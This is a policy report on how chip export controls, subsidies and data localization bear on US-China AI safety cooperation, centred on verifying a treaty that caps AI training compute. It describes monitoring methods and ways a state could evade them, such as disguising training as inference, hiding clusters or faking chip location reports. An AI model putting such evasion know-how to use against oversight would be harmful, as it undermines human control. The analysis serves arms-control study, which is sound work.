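# Economic nationalism and international cooperation on AI safety

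## What economic nationalism in AI is, and what AI safety cooperation consists of

Economic nationalism is the view that economic activity should serve the power and independence of the nation, together with the policies that follow from this view. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) by treating the specialised processors that train and run AI models as national assets, and increasingly the data and the models themselves. They restrict sales abroad, pay companies to produce at home, and require some data to stay inside the country.

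AI safety cooperation is joint action by two or more states to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. These harms include AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI help with building biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Any of these can start in one country and do damage in another, so even a careful government's own rules give it only limited protection.

Economic nationalism and safety cooperation in AI often overlap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 and restricts Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centers outside China. On the same day, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent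 announced afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and insisted that this had nothing to do with the countries' competition. If he is right, trade policy and safety policy can proceed separately, but if he is wrong, a dispute over chips could wreck a safety agreement, or a concession on chips could help secure one. The question is whether treating AI as a national economic asset makes it harder or easier for states to agree on safety measures and to check that the others keep them.

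### Protectionism, industrial policy and security policy

Economic nationalism long predates computers. In *Does Economic Nationalism Have a Philosophy?* (2025), the historian Stefan Link reviews two recent histories of the subject and finds it nearly everywhere in the modern world economy, from Egypt under Muhammad Ali to Meiji Japan and Perón's Argentina. Its best-known theorist, the German Friedrich List, argued in 1841 that a nation should care more about its capacity to produce wealth than about the wealth it already holds. On this view, a nation gained more from building weaving machinery than from buying British cloth.

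China is having a similar argument about Nvidia's H200, an American AI chip that Washington is willing to license for sale there. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society reports in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on US-China technology relations, that Beijing deliberately slowed purchases while officials debated whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. List may still be a poor guide to the present. In *The Diversity of Economic Nationalism*, the political economist Eric Helleiner (2021) identifies American populist conservatism and Chinese developmentalism as the two strands that matter most to the world economy. He thinks Henry Carey, a nineteenth-century Philadelphia protectionist, and Sun Yat-sen explain them better than List does. The United States and China are also the two countries whose agreement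 would matter most in AI.

Protectionism, which shields home producers from foreign competitors, is narrower than economic nationalism. The economist Marvin Suesse, who wrote one of the books that Link reviews, observes that protectionists usually speak for a special interest and so have trouble looking legitimate. Nationalist arguments give them that legitimacy. But nationalists have also used open trade when it suited them. Link cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which opened Western consumer markets to Chinese exports.

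AI supplies two newer examples, neither of which keeps foreign products out. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the American AI Exports Program, under which the US government promotes overseas sales of complete packages of American AI technology, with the stated aim of national leadership in AI. Most Chinese labs publish their models' source code and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and charge far less than foreign rivals. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that this openness reinforces China's industrial dominance.

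Industrial policy is state action, such as subsidies, loans or guaranteed purchases, to build up chosen domestic industries. A government can use it to revive a poor region or cut carbon emissions without seeking national power, so it is not always a form of economic nationalism. In *The New Economic Nationalism*, De Bolle, Cohen-Setton and Sarsenbayev nevertheless treat it as central to economic nationalism, along with tariffs and other kinds of state support.

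Economists also disagree about whether harm to foreigners belongs in the definition. In *Measuring the Rise of Economic Nationalism*, De Bolle and Zettelmeyer searched the platforms of about 55 large parties in the G20 countries for policies that stress sovereignty, reject multilateralism and advance national interests at the expense of foreign ones. The economist Dani Rodrik (2023), by contrast, draws on East Asia's history to argue that a nationalism focused on building a strong, inclusive economy at home can benefit the rest of the world. Including the rejection of multilateralism in the definition assumes that economic nationalism hinders cooperation before any cases are examined, while a definition based on national power and independence leaves that question open.

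Security policy aims to protect a state from attack and coercion. In principle, this differs from building a strong economy, but economic nationalists have always valued industry partly as a source of military strength. The two aims are very hard to separate for AI chips, because the same processor can run a customer-service chatbot or search an enemy's network for weaknesses.

### The dispute over chip export controls

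An export control is a rule that forbids selling listed goods, software or services abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China under such rules since October 2022, and its officials defend them as security measures. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, recounts that the government extended the rules a year later to deny China chips "critical for military advantage" and the machines for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, gave the same kind of reason for the November 2026 rule, saying that Chinese users should not be able to rent abroad the computing power they may not import (BIS 2026).

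Chinese officials reject this account. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far and suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry made the same complaint and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

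The best evidence for the American account is that the controls cost American companies sales. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel may not sell their most advanced chips in China. A government that cared only about its chipmakers' sales would be unlikely to impose such a ban.

Other facts favour the Chinese account, or at least a mixed one:

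- In November 2025 BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended controls from listed companies to their affiliates, for one year. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes the suspension as part of the US-China trade deal.
- In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began to judge them case by case, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
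- The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster's lawyers point out an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American parent companies. Perhaps American companies are easier to police. The exclusion also hands them an advantage in five markets.
- The lawyers who wrote Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) found that from the start of 2025 to mid-2026 the government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool, where earlier it had used them mainly for national security.

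The Affiliates Rule is the most awkward of these for Washington, which traded the control for a commercial truce. Even so, a government may give up a measure it sincerely thought useful if it gets enough in return. China has acted in the same way. It restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals that foreign manufacturers depend on, then suspended those controls until November 2026 as relations improved. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks both governments have overdone the "weaponization" of supply chains.

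Outsiders cannot determine the motive behind a policy, so this report defines economic nationalism without reference to motive. The term means the view that economic activity should serve the nation's power and independence, and the policies that follow from that view. Chip export controls count because denying a rival computing hardware raises a nation's relative power, whether the official who signed the order feared Chinese weapons or wanted market share for American firms. This definition is wide enough to include some controls that almost any government would want, so the label is not a criticism.

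### The instruments

Export controls are the most visible instrument that governments use in AI. The November 2026 rule extends them beyond shipments to remote access, meaning the renting of chips in a data center in another country. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant amount of compute (calculation for training or running AI models) to companies headquartered in China.

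Chip subsidies are grants, cheap loans or tax credits for making chips domestically. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, and China has run state investment funds for its chip industry since 2014.

A tariff is a tax on imports. Tariffs affect AI directly when they apply to chips or servers, and indirectly when governments bargain with them. The United States and China have proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's non-strategic goods. In November 2026 they postponed decisions on both the cuts and the future of their tariff truce until a summit in December.

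Data localization is a requirement that certain data be stored or processed inside a country, or not leave it without permission. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and important data in the country. Such laws mostly predate current AI models, but they can apply to training data and to the logs an investigator would want after an accident.

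Limits on foreign access to models are the newest instrument. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as novel in treating a model as a controlled item and remote use of the model as an export. The department had lifted the controls by early July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

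Chinese officials have since discussed their own restrictions on both closed and downloadable models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* stressed that nothing had been decided as of July.

### The supply chain for AI chips

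An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD in the United States, and Huawei in China, design these chips. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories and send their designs to foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the most advanced kind.

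Packaging plants then join each processor to stacks of fast memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of that memory. The finished chips go into servers in data centers, and cloud companies rent out access to them. The chain starts with raw materials, and China controls many of the critical ones, as BOFIT notes.

Governments apply pressure at the narrow points in this chain. American controls cover chips, chipmaking machines, memory and now data centers, while China's leverage is its minerals. Taiwan bars TSMC from taking its most advanced processes abroad, which Feifei Hung, in the DigiChina forum, reads as a sign that Taipei knows its technological edge needs protecting. An inspector compiling a chip register, a record of how many AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are, would start at the same points, because a handful of factories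 is far easier to watch than thousands of buyers.

### Four levels of safety cooperation

The four levels of cooperation below are ordered by how much a state must disclose and give up, from very little to a great deal.

**Exchanging information and incident warnings.** Governments tell each other about risks and warn each other when something goes wrong, and each decides what to disclose. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Steve Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) cautioned as the summit closed that it had produced no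 formal AI agreement, only plans for an incident line. The two powers therefore do cooperate at this level, though the channel had not yet been set up when they announced it.

**Joint testing of models.** Experts from several states test models together and compare results. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and failures, do most of this work. Ten of them, counting the European Union's, form an international network that includes the United States but not China, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). So joint testing exists among mostly allied states.

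*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the network's third exercise, which tested AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to check whether states had kept their promises. AISI's list of participants does not include the United States, though the American institute remains in the network, where it intends to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). The United States and China cooperate less. Their dialogue is meant to share testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), and sharing methods is a more limited form of cooperation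 than testing a model together.

**Declared limits** are promises by a state not to do something, which other states accept without verification. One example is the November 2026 understanding on military AI between the United States and China. According to Bessent, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the pledge will work in practice. Its scope depends heavily on what counts as "major".

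**Verified limits.** A verified limit is a promise backed by verification, the procedures by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping its promise. States might, for instance, cap the compute used to train any one model and open their data centers to inspection. As of December 2026, no verified limit on AI exists between states.

States need not reach these levels in order. Washington and Beijing have a declared limit but no joint testing, which is understandable because a pledge that nobody checks exposes no chip, model or data center to a rival. Bessent's claim that safety and competition are separate matters is most plausible for this kind of pledge. Joint testing and verified limits would give foreign officials contact with the chips, models and data centers that economic nationalists want to guard.

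Each instrument could plausibly help cooperation or harm it. The entries below are conjectures to be tested against the evidence.

| Instrument | Level it could touch most | How it might help | How it might hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Verified limits | Licences and sales records show where chips went | Buyers turn to smugglers or home-made chips that no outsider has counted |
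| Chip subsidies | Verified limits | More chips come from plants within reach of a government willing to open them | More countries make chips, so inspectors have more factories to watch |
| Tariffs | Information exchange, declared limits | A tariff cut can pay for a safety pledge | A trade quarrel can halt the safety talks |
| Data localization | Joint testing, incident warnings | A government can demand records from servers on its own soil | Foreign testers cannot take data or logs home |
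| Limits on foreign access to models | Joint testing | A government that can hold back a model can insist on tests before release | Foreign institutes cannot reach the models they need to test |

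## How an agreement to limit AI training would be verified

No two states have agreed to a verified limit on AI, so any account of what one would require in practice has to rely on a hypothetical case. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes one in which the United States and China each promise to declare in advance any training run (the long computation that sets a model's weights) that exceeds a set amount of compute, and to let the other side monitor it. An undeclared run above the threshold is a breach.

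Under the agreement, either country may train models of any size, as long as it warns the other. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks both governments might accept this if each expects the competition to continue and doubts that a lead would last. A government that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to give warning, and no inspection scheme can change that incentive.

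National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of what their chips do. A joint secretariat would compare extracts from these records with an inventory of chips. If they did not match, the secretariat would ask for managed access, an inspection under rules that let a site hide irrelevant information while still showing that it complies.

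Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' job into four claims to confirm:

- The declared work happened as described.
- It obeyed the rules.
- The known data centers did no other large job on the side.
- Nobody has a hidden cluster.

A state that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so the scheme is roughly as reliable as its weakest check.

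Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, also describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power draw. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In 2025 they judged that the human layers could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round the hardware layers until much more research was done.

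### How many chips a secret run needs

A training run takes a certain number of operations, and each chip can do only so many in the time available:

chips needed = operations / (operations per second per chip × share of time used well × seconds)

Suppose the threshold is 10^27 operations, a hundred times the 10^25 that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives as a typical trigger for closer scrutiny in regulatory proposals. Nvidia's H200 chip does about 10^15 operations per second. Companies rarely publish the share of time their chips spend on useful work, but at an assumed 40 percent, a chip of that speed completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A run at the threshold would therefore need about 290,000 such chips to finish in that time.

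Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the same numerical precision, which cuts the number needed to about 116,000. A violator willing to train for longer would need fewer.

| Chip speed (operations per second) | Chips for a 100-day run | Chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (about an H200) | 290,000 | 79,000 |
| 2.5 × 10^15 (about a Blackwell) | 116,000 | 32,000 |

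Small leaks therefore do not matter much under this agreement. Five thousand smuggled H200s would need almost sixteen years to finish the run. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s, the H200's equally fast predecessor, during 2024. Finishing the run secretly in 100 days would have required between a seventh and a fifth of that year's supply.

An error in a large inventory is more dangerous than a leak. If a country holds three million chips and inspectors cannot account for a tenth of them, that gap is big enough to hide the training run. The country could also combine hidden chips with secret use of declared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the alarm for each check at half the threshold, or about 145,000 of the slower chips in this case.

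The tolerable gap also shrinks over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years, roughly 32,000 of the slower chips could train in 100 days a model that once took 290,000. That run would also fall below the threshold, so nobody would have to declare it. Unless the two governments keep lowering the threshold, the agreement will gradually stop covering the models it was written for.

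### From the first count to a suspected breach

Of the ways to verify an agreement, counting AI chips needs the least new technology. Each state would declare which data centers hold the chips, how many they hold and who owns them, and inspectors would check a random sample against a chip register. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the register and inspections could be running within a year if governments wanted them. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. The millions already sold are harder to track because, as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody had kept central records of them.

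One proposal is to count chips rather than data centers, partly for political reasons. At the time of the proposal, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to uses other than AI, and some of the buildings ran classified government networks. A rule that opened every large data center to inspection would expose far more than is needed to verify the agreement.

After counting the chips, inspectors would have to keep track of where they are. They could install cameras facing the racks and monitor the gates, much as American inspectors monitored the gates of a Russian missile plant under the START treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take less than two years to arrange. Chips that report their own location would make many visits unnecessary, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that the cryptographic keys on existing chips are secure enough to stop a state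 from faking the location reports.

Confirming what the chips are doing is much harder. The usual proposal is compute accounting, in which the operator logs how it used its chip-hours and inspectors verify enough of the log to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could verify a log in several ways, but each has a serious weakness.

- *Running part of the work again.* Inspectors repeat random segments of a declared run on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. This needs the model's code and weights, which may be among the most valuable secrets a country has. A trusted computer of this kind would also have to be built, possibly in a neutral country.
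- *Reading the power draw.* Training tends to work chips harder than inference, the running of a finished model for its users. In Scher and Thiergart's example, useful work takes 40 percent of the time in training and 20 percent in inference. A state could slow its training to look like inference, at the price of twice the time or twice the chips, and a government might well pay that.
- *Certificates from the chips themselves.* Security features could make a chip sign a record of every job. Their history is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component. Replacing four million H100s that turned out to have a flaw would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.
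- *Taps on the traffic between chips.* Devices that both sides have vetted could log a sample of the data passing through a cluster. The most complete version would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that they package together with the chips.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method if governments need one soon. Operators would divide their chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for text inference but not for ordinary large-scale training, in which the groups have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Inspectors would need cameras and physical access but would never see the code. The limit might also block legitimate image and video services, and training methods that need less communication could eventually get around it.

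Some of the tools for verification already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which it tested a model inside a protected area of a chip. The pilot shows that the method can work when all the parties cooperate. A verifier of an agreement to limit training, however, has to assume that the chip designer, the cloud company and the government are colluding against it. Baker and colleagues found that security researchers had hardly worked on that situation. One programme in the field gave out $4.1 million in 2024.

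Satellites cannot reliably find undeclared sites. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and from above it may look like any other industrial building. The 290,000 chips in the example would fill 58 such sites and draw about 350 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide that many sites if it had the chips and accepted the extra cost of training across many locations.

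This leaves people as the main source of information. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. These figures probably exclude the staff who build and maintain the data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes interviewing people outside the research, such as air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors. It also suggests that police pose as buyers and sellers of smuggled chips.

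It is uncertain how well verification would work. A government can staff a secret project with a small, loyal and closely watched group, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Nuclear inspection offers some encouragement because violations have been discovered, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of them from national intelligence services instead of finding them itself. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to trust those of other countries.

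Responses to a suspected violation should start small. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe steps: ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand closer monitoring there, demand that a computing cluster pause its work, and finally impose partial penalties. Refusing to cooperate can itself count as a breach, as it does in nuclear inspections.

Detecting violations quickly matters more for AI training than in most arms control. If inspectors visit a site every six months, a 100-day training run can begin and end between visits. Daley points out that a scheme that catches a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious sites.

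### Why proof of compliance gives away secrets

Many of the difficulties above would disappear if each side could inspect the other's data centers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states usually refuse inspections because an inspection that shows a base holds no forbidden weapons can also show how to attack the base. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state, and often no level of monitoring does both.

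Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the condition under which the first state will not cheat in secret is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheating side forfeits. G is how much better off the cheating side is with the new weapon than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

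With the invented values λ = 0.3, S = 4 and k = 1, monitoring has to catch 29 percent of attempts if G is 10 and 93 percent if G is 16. The more decisive governments expect advanced AI to be, the larger the share of attempts monitoring must catch.

The second condition is an upper limit on monitoring. The more a state learns by monitoring the other side, the better its prospects in a war or an arms race, and past some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most that is safe to allow. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing useful, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could increase monitoring as much as necessary without making either side less secure.

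"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that inspections thorough enough to verify compliance can also reveal secrets that threaten a state's security. Its evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In the starkest case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Three selected cases cannot show how often this happens, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. The problem is still hard to dismiss for AI. According to the paper, it becomes severe when other secrets are kept in the same place as the thing being inspected, and Daley notes that a single training cluster may serve commercial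 products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Economic nationalism gives governments more information to protect. If a government regards a company's training methods as a national asset, it will see a leak to a foreign inspector as harming the nation as well as the company, and it will allow less monitoring, even though deterring cheating still requires just as much.

### Where AI compute fits among other technologies

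*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks why states have managed to control some technologies with civilian uses and not others. It uses two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector might learn by accident.

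They rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Because some technologies changed category over time, there are 29 cases, which fall into four patterns.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with several kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, checked by intelligence services or limited inspections. |
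| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and present-day drones. Almost no agreements. |

AI chips are not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors. They expect AI in general to fall into what they call the "dead zone", along with cyber weapons, because an AI system's purpose is hidden in its code and nearly every industry and military branch will use AI.

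The forecast may be too pessimistic for the agreement considered here. Inspectors would only have to determine whether someone had performed more than 10^27 operations without declaring it, not whether a model is military or civilian. That much computing requires many chips and a lot of power and cooling. Daley therefore places advanced AI compute between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of verification. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, while the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

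AI compute scores about as high as anything could on integration. It scores fairly well on distinguishability as long as large training runs need large clusters. That puts it closest to warships and aircraft, where states did reach agreements but kept inspectors at a distance. It would move towards the dead zone if training spread over many small sites, or if developers gave models new abilities mainly by letting finished models compute for longer, which a limit on training would not restrict.

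The military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States wanted inspections of both missile sites and space-launch sites before it would agree to a freeze on missiles, because the same rockets served both purposes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in silos while space rockets still stood on open pads. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Nobody had designed the missiles to be easy to recognise, but dividing AI chips into groups with slow links between them would be a deliberate attempt to make permitted uses recognisable, since a cluster built that way is visibly unsuited to large training runs.

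### How doubt and secrecy feed each other

Even good monitoring leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

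Daley argues that in AI the problem reinforces itself. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying.

Better monitoring technology can increase the risk of exposing secrets. An AI system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at inferring a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, and a government must allow for what a rival could extract from stored records years later. Daley's remedy is "filterability", in which the two sides would test beforehand what each monitoring method reveals besides compliance, and the inspected side could audit what the monitors kept. He concedes that whether this can work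 against a hostile state is conjecture. The concern that monitoring exposes too much rests on an analogy with nuclear talks, and no AI negotiation has yet gone far enough to test it.

### What the checks need from trade policy

Counting chips requires sales records, which chipmakers have, and export licences help track chips across borders. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a way to halt large training runs worldwide, list checks on chip buyers and a global register as ways to trace chips. If export controls keep chips concentrated in a few countries, fewer governments have to join the agreement. This works only if the excluded countries can't make their own chips or smuggle them in.

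Hidden data centers are easier to find when countries share suppliers. A data center needs specialised cooling, power and networking equipment, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' documents to find undeclared sites. A foreign supplier is a more useful source of evidence than a domestic one, because the domestic supplier answers to the government under suspicion. If the United States and China each replace the other's firms with their own, they lose these foreign sources.

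Inspections need foreign staff on site, and trade rules may treat those staff as a risk. Under the US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, a Chinese inspector would have needed a licence to use the models unless the agreement made an exception.

Checking how the chips are used requires hardware that both sides trust, and export controls obstruct this. When inspectors repeat part of a training run, the inspecting side is supposed to supply and guard the computers. To check an American run, China would need either advanced American chips, which US rules restrict, or a version of the American code rewritten for Chinese chips, an option Baker and colleagues mention. They also suggest that each side physically scan the other's monitoring devices and oversee their manufacture, which could mean opening factories to the other side that both governments are subsidising and trying to protect.

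Verification could also benefit trade policy. Baker and colleagues argue that if it could reliably show what an exported chip was doing, the United States might replace export bans on whole countries with rules on particular uses, and American companies could sell more.

Daley's list of consequences for cheating includes suspending each other's market access, and Baker and colleagues include export controls among the possible penalties. Both penalties are weaker to the extent that the two countries have already cut trade with each other for other reasons.

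## Export controls, chip subsidies and the count of the world's AI chips

By the arithmetic above, a secret training run of 10^27 operations would need about 290,000 chips of the H200's speed for 100 days. To notice that many missing, the keeper of a chip register must know fairly exactly how many chips exist and who has them. US export controls already require companies to record some of this information, but they also give Chinese buyers a reason to get chips without leaving paperwork.

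### The rules since 2022

BIS's first chip controls, issued on October 7, 2022, set limits on a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes how Nvidia adapted. It sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower links. After BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) banned those chips too, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but enough memory bandwidth to run finished models well.

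In 2024 BIS created a class of pre-approved data centers that could receive controlled chips more easily, and that December it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The Biden administration's last rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), went furthest, extending chip licensing worldwide and adding a control on the weights of some advanced models. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in a large middle tier, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027 under the rule.

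The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not repeal it until November 2026. Feith (2026), a fellow of the Hudson Institute, argued in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, that this allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore to buy servers full of Blackwell chips for months. BIS (2026) maintained in guidance issued on May 31, 2026 that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies was older than the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. Feith wants a full accounting of what was shipped and to whom, which would also be useful to anyone compiling a register of chips.

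US policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times. The US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after which China restricted imports of it. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the much stronger H200, and a January 2026 rule set the terms.

The November 2026 rule on remote access ended an exemption for cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the exemption to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS held that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers that already rent significant compute to Chinese-owned companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence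 or risk losing future chip supplies. Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed, or about 760 H100s at Rhodium Group's conversion rate.

### What licences record

An exporter that applies for a licence has to tell the government what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. The January 2026 rule on the H200 asks for much more than that. To get a case-by-case review, BIS requires the applicant to supply or certify:

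- how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States, since sales to China and Macau may not exceed half that number;
- that an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment;
- how the buyer secures its site and screens its own customers;
- which remote users are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or six other places.

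The H200 paperwork covers everything that a chip register needs and adds who is using the chips from a distance.

The November rule extends such record-keeping to data centers outside China. Their operators must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, and need a licence if they start serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive. For exports to the five countries that BIS considers prone to diversion, buyers with American parents are exempt from the licence only if the transactions are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) puts the reporting interval at one month. The rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a controlled data-center chip. This is the most useful part for a register, because it covers chips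 before they can go missing.

Because the threshold is 760 chips, a company that wanted to rent 290,000 H100s without triggering a licence would have to spread them over about 380 data centers. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule counts sites together if their networks let them work as one. Sites that jointly train a single large model would probably have to be connected that way.

Licence records have gaps. Data centers need no licence for chips that run "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, and those chips could later run something else. The records also describe a chip only at the time of sale, and after that the government depends on the buyer's honesty or on an inspection.

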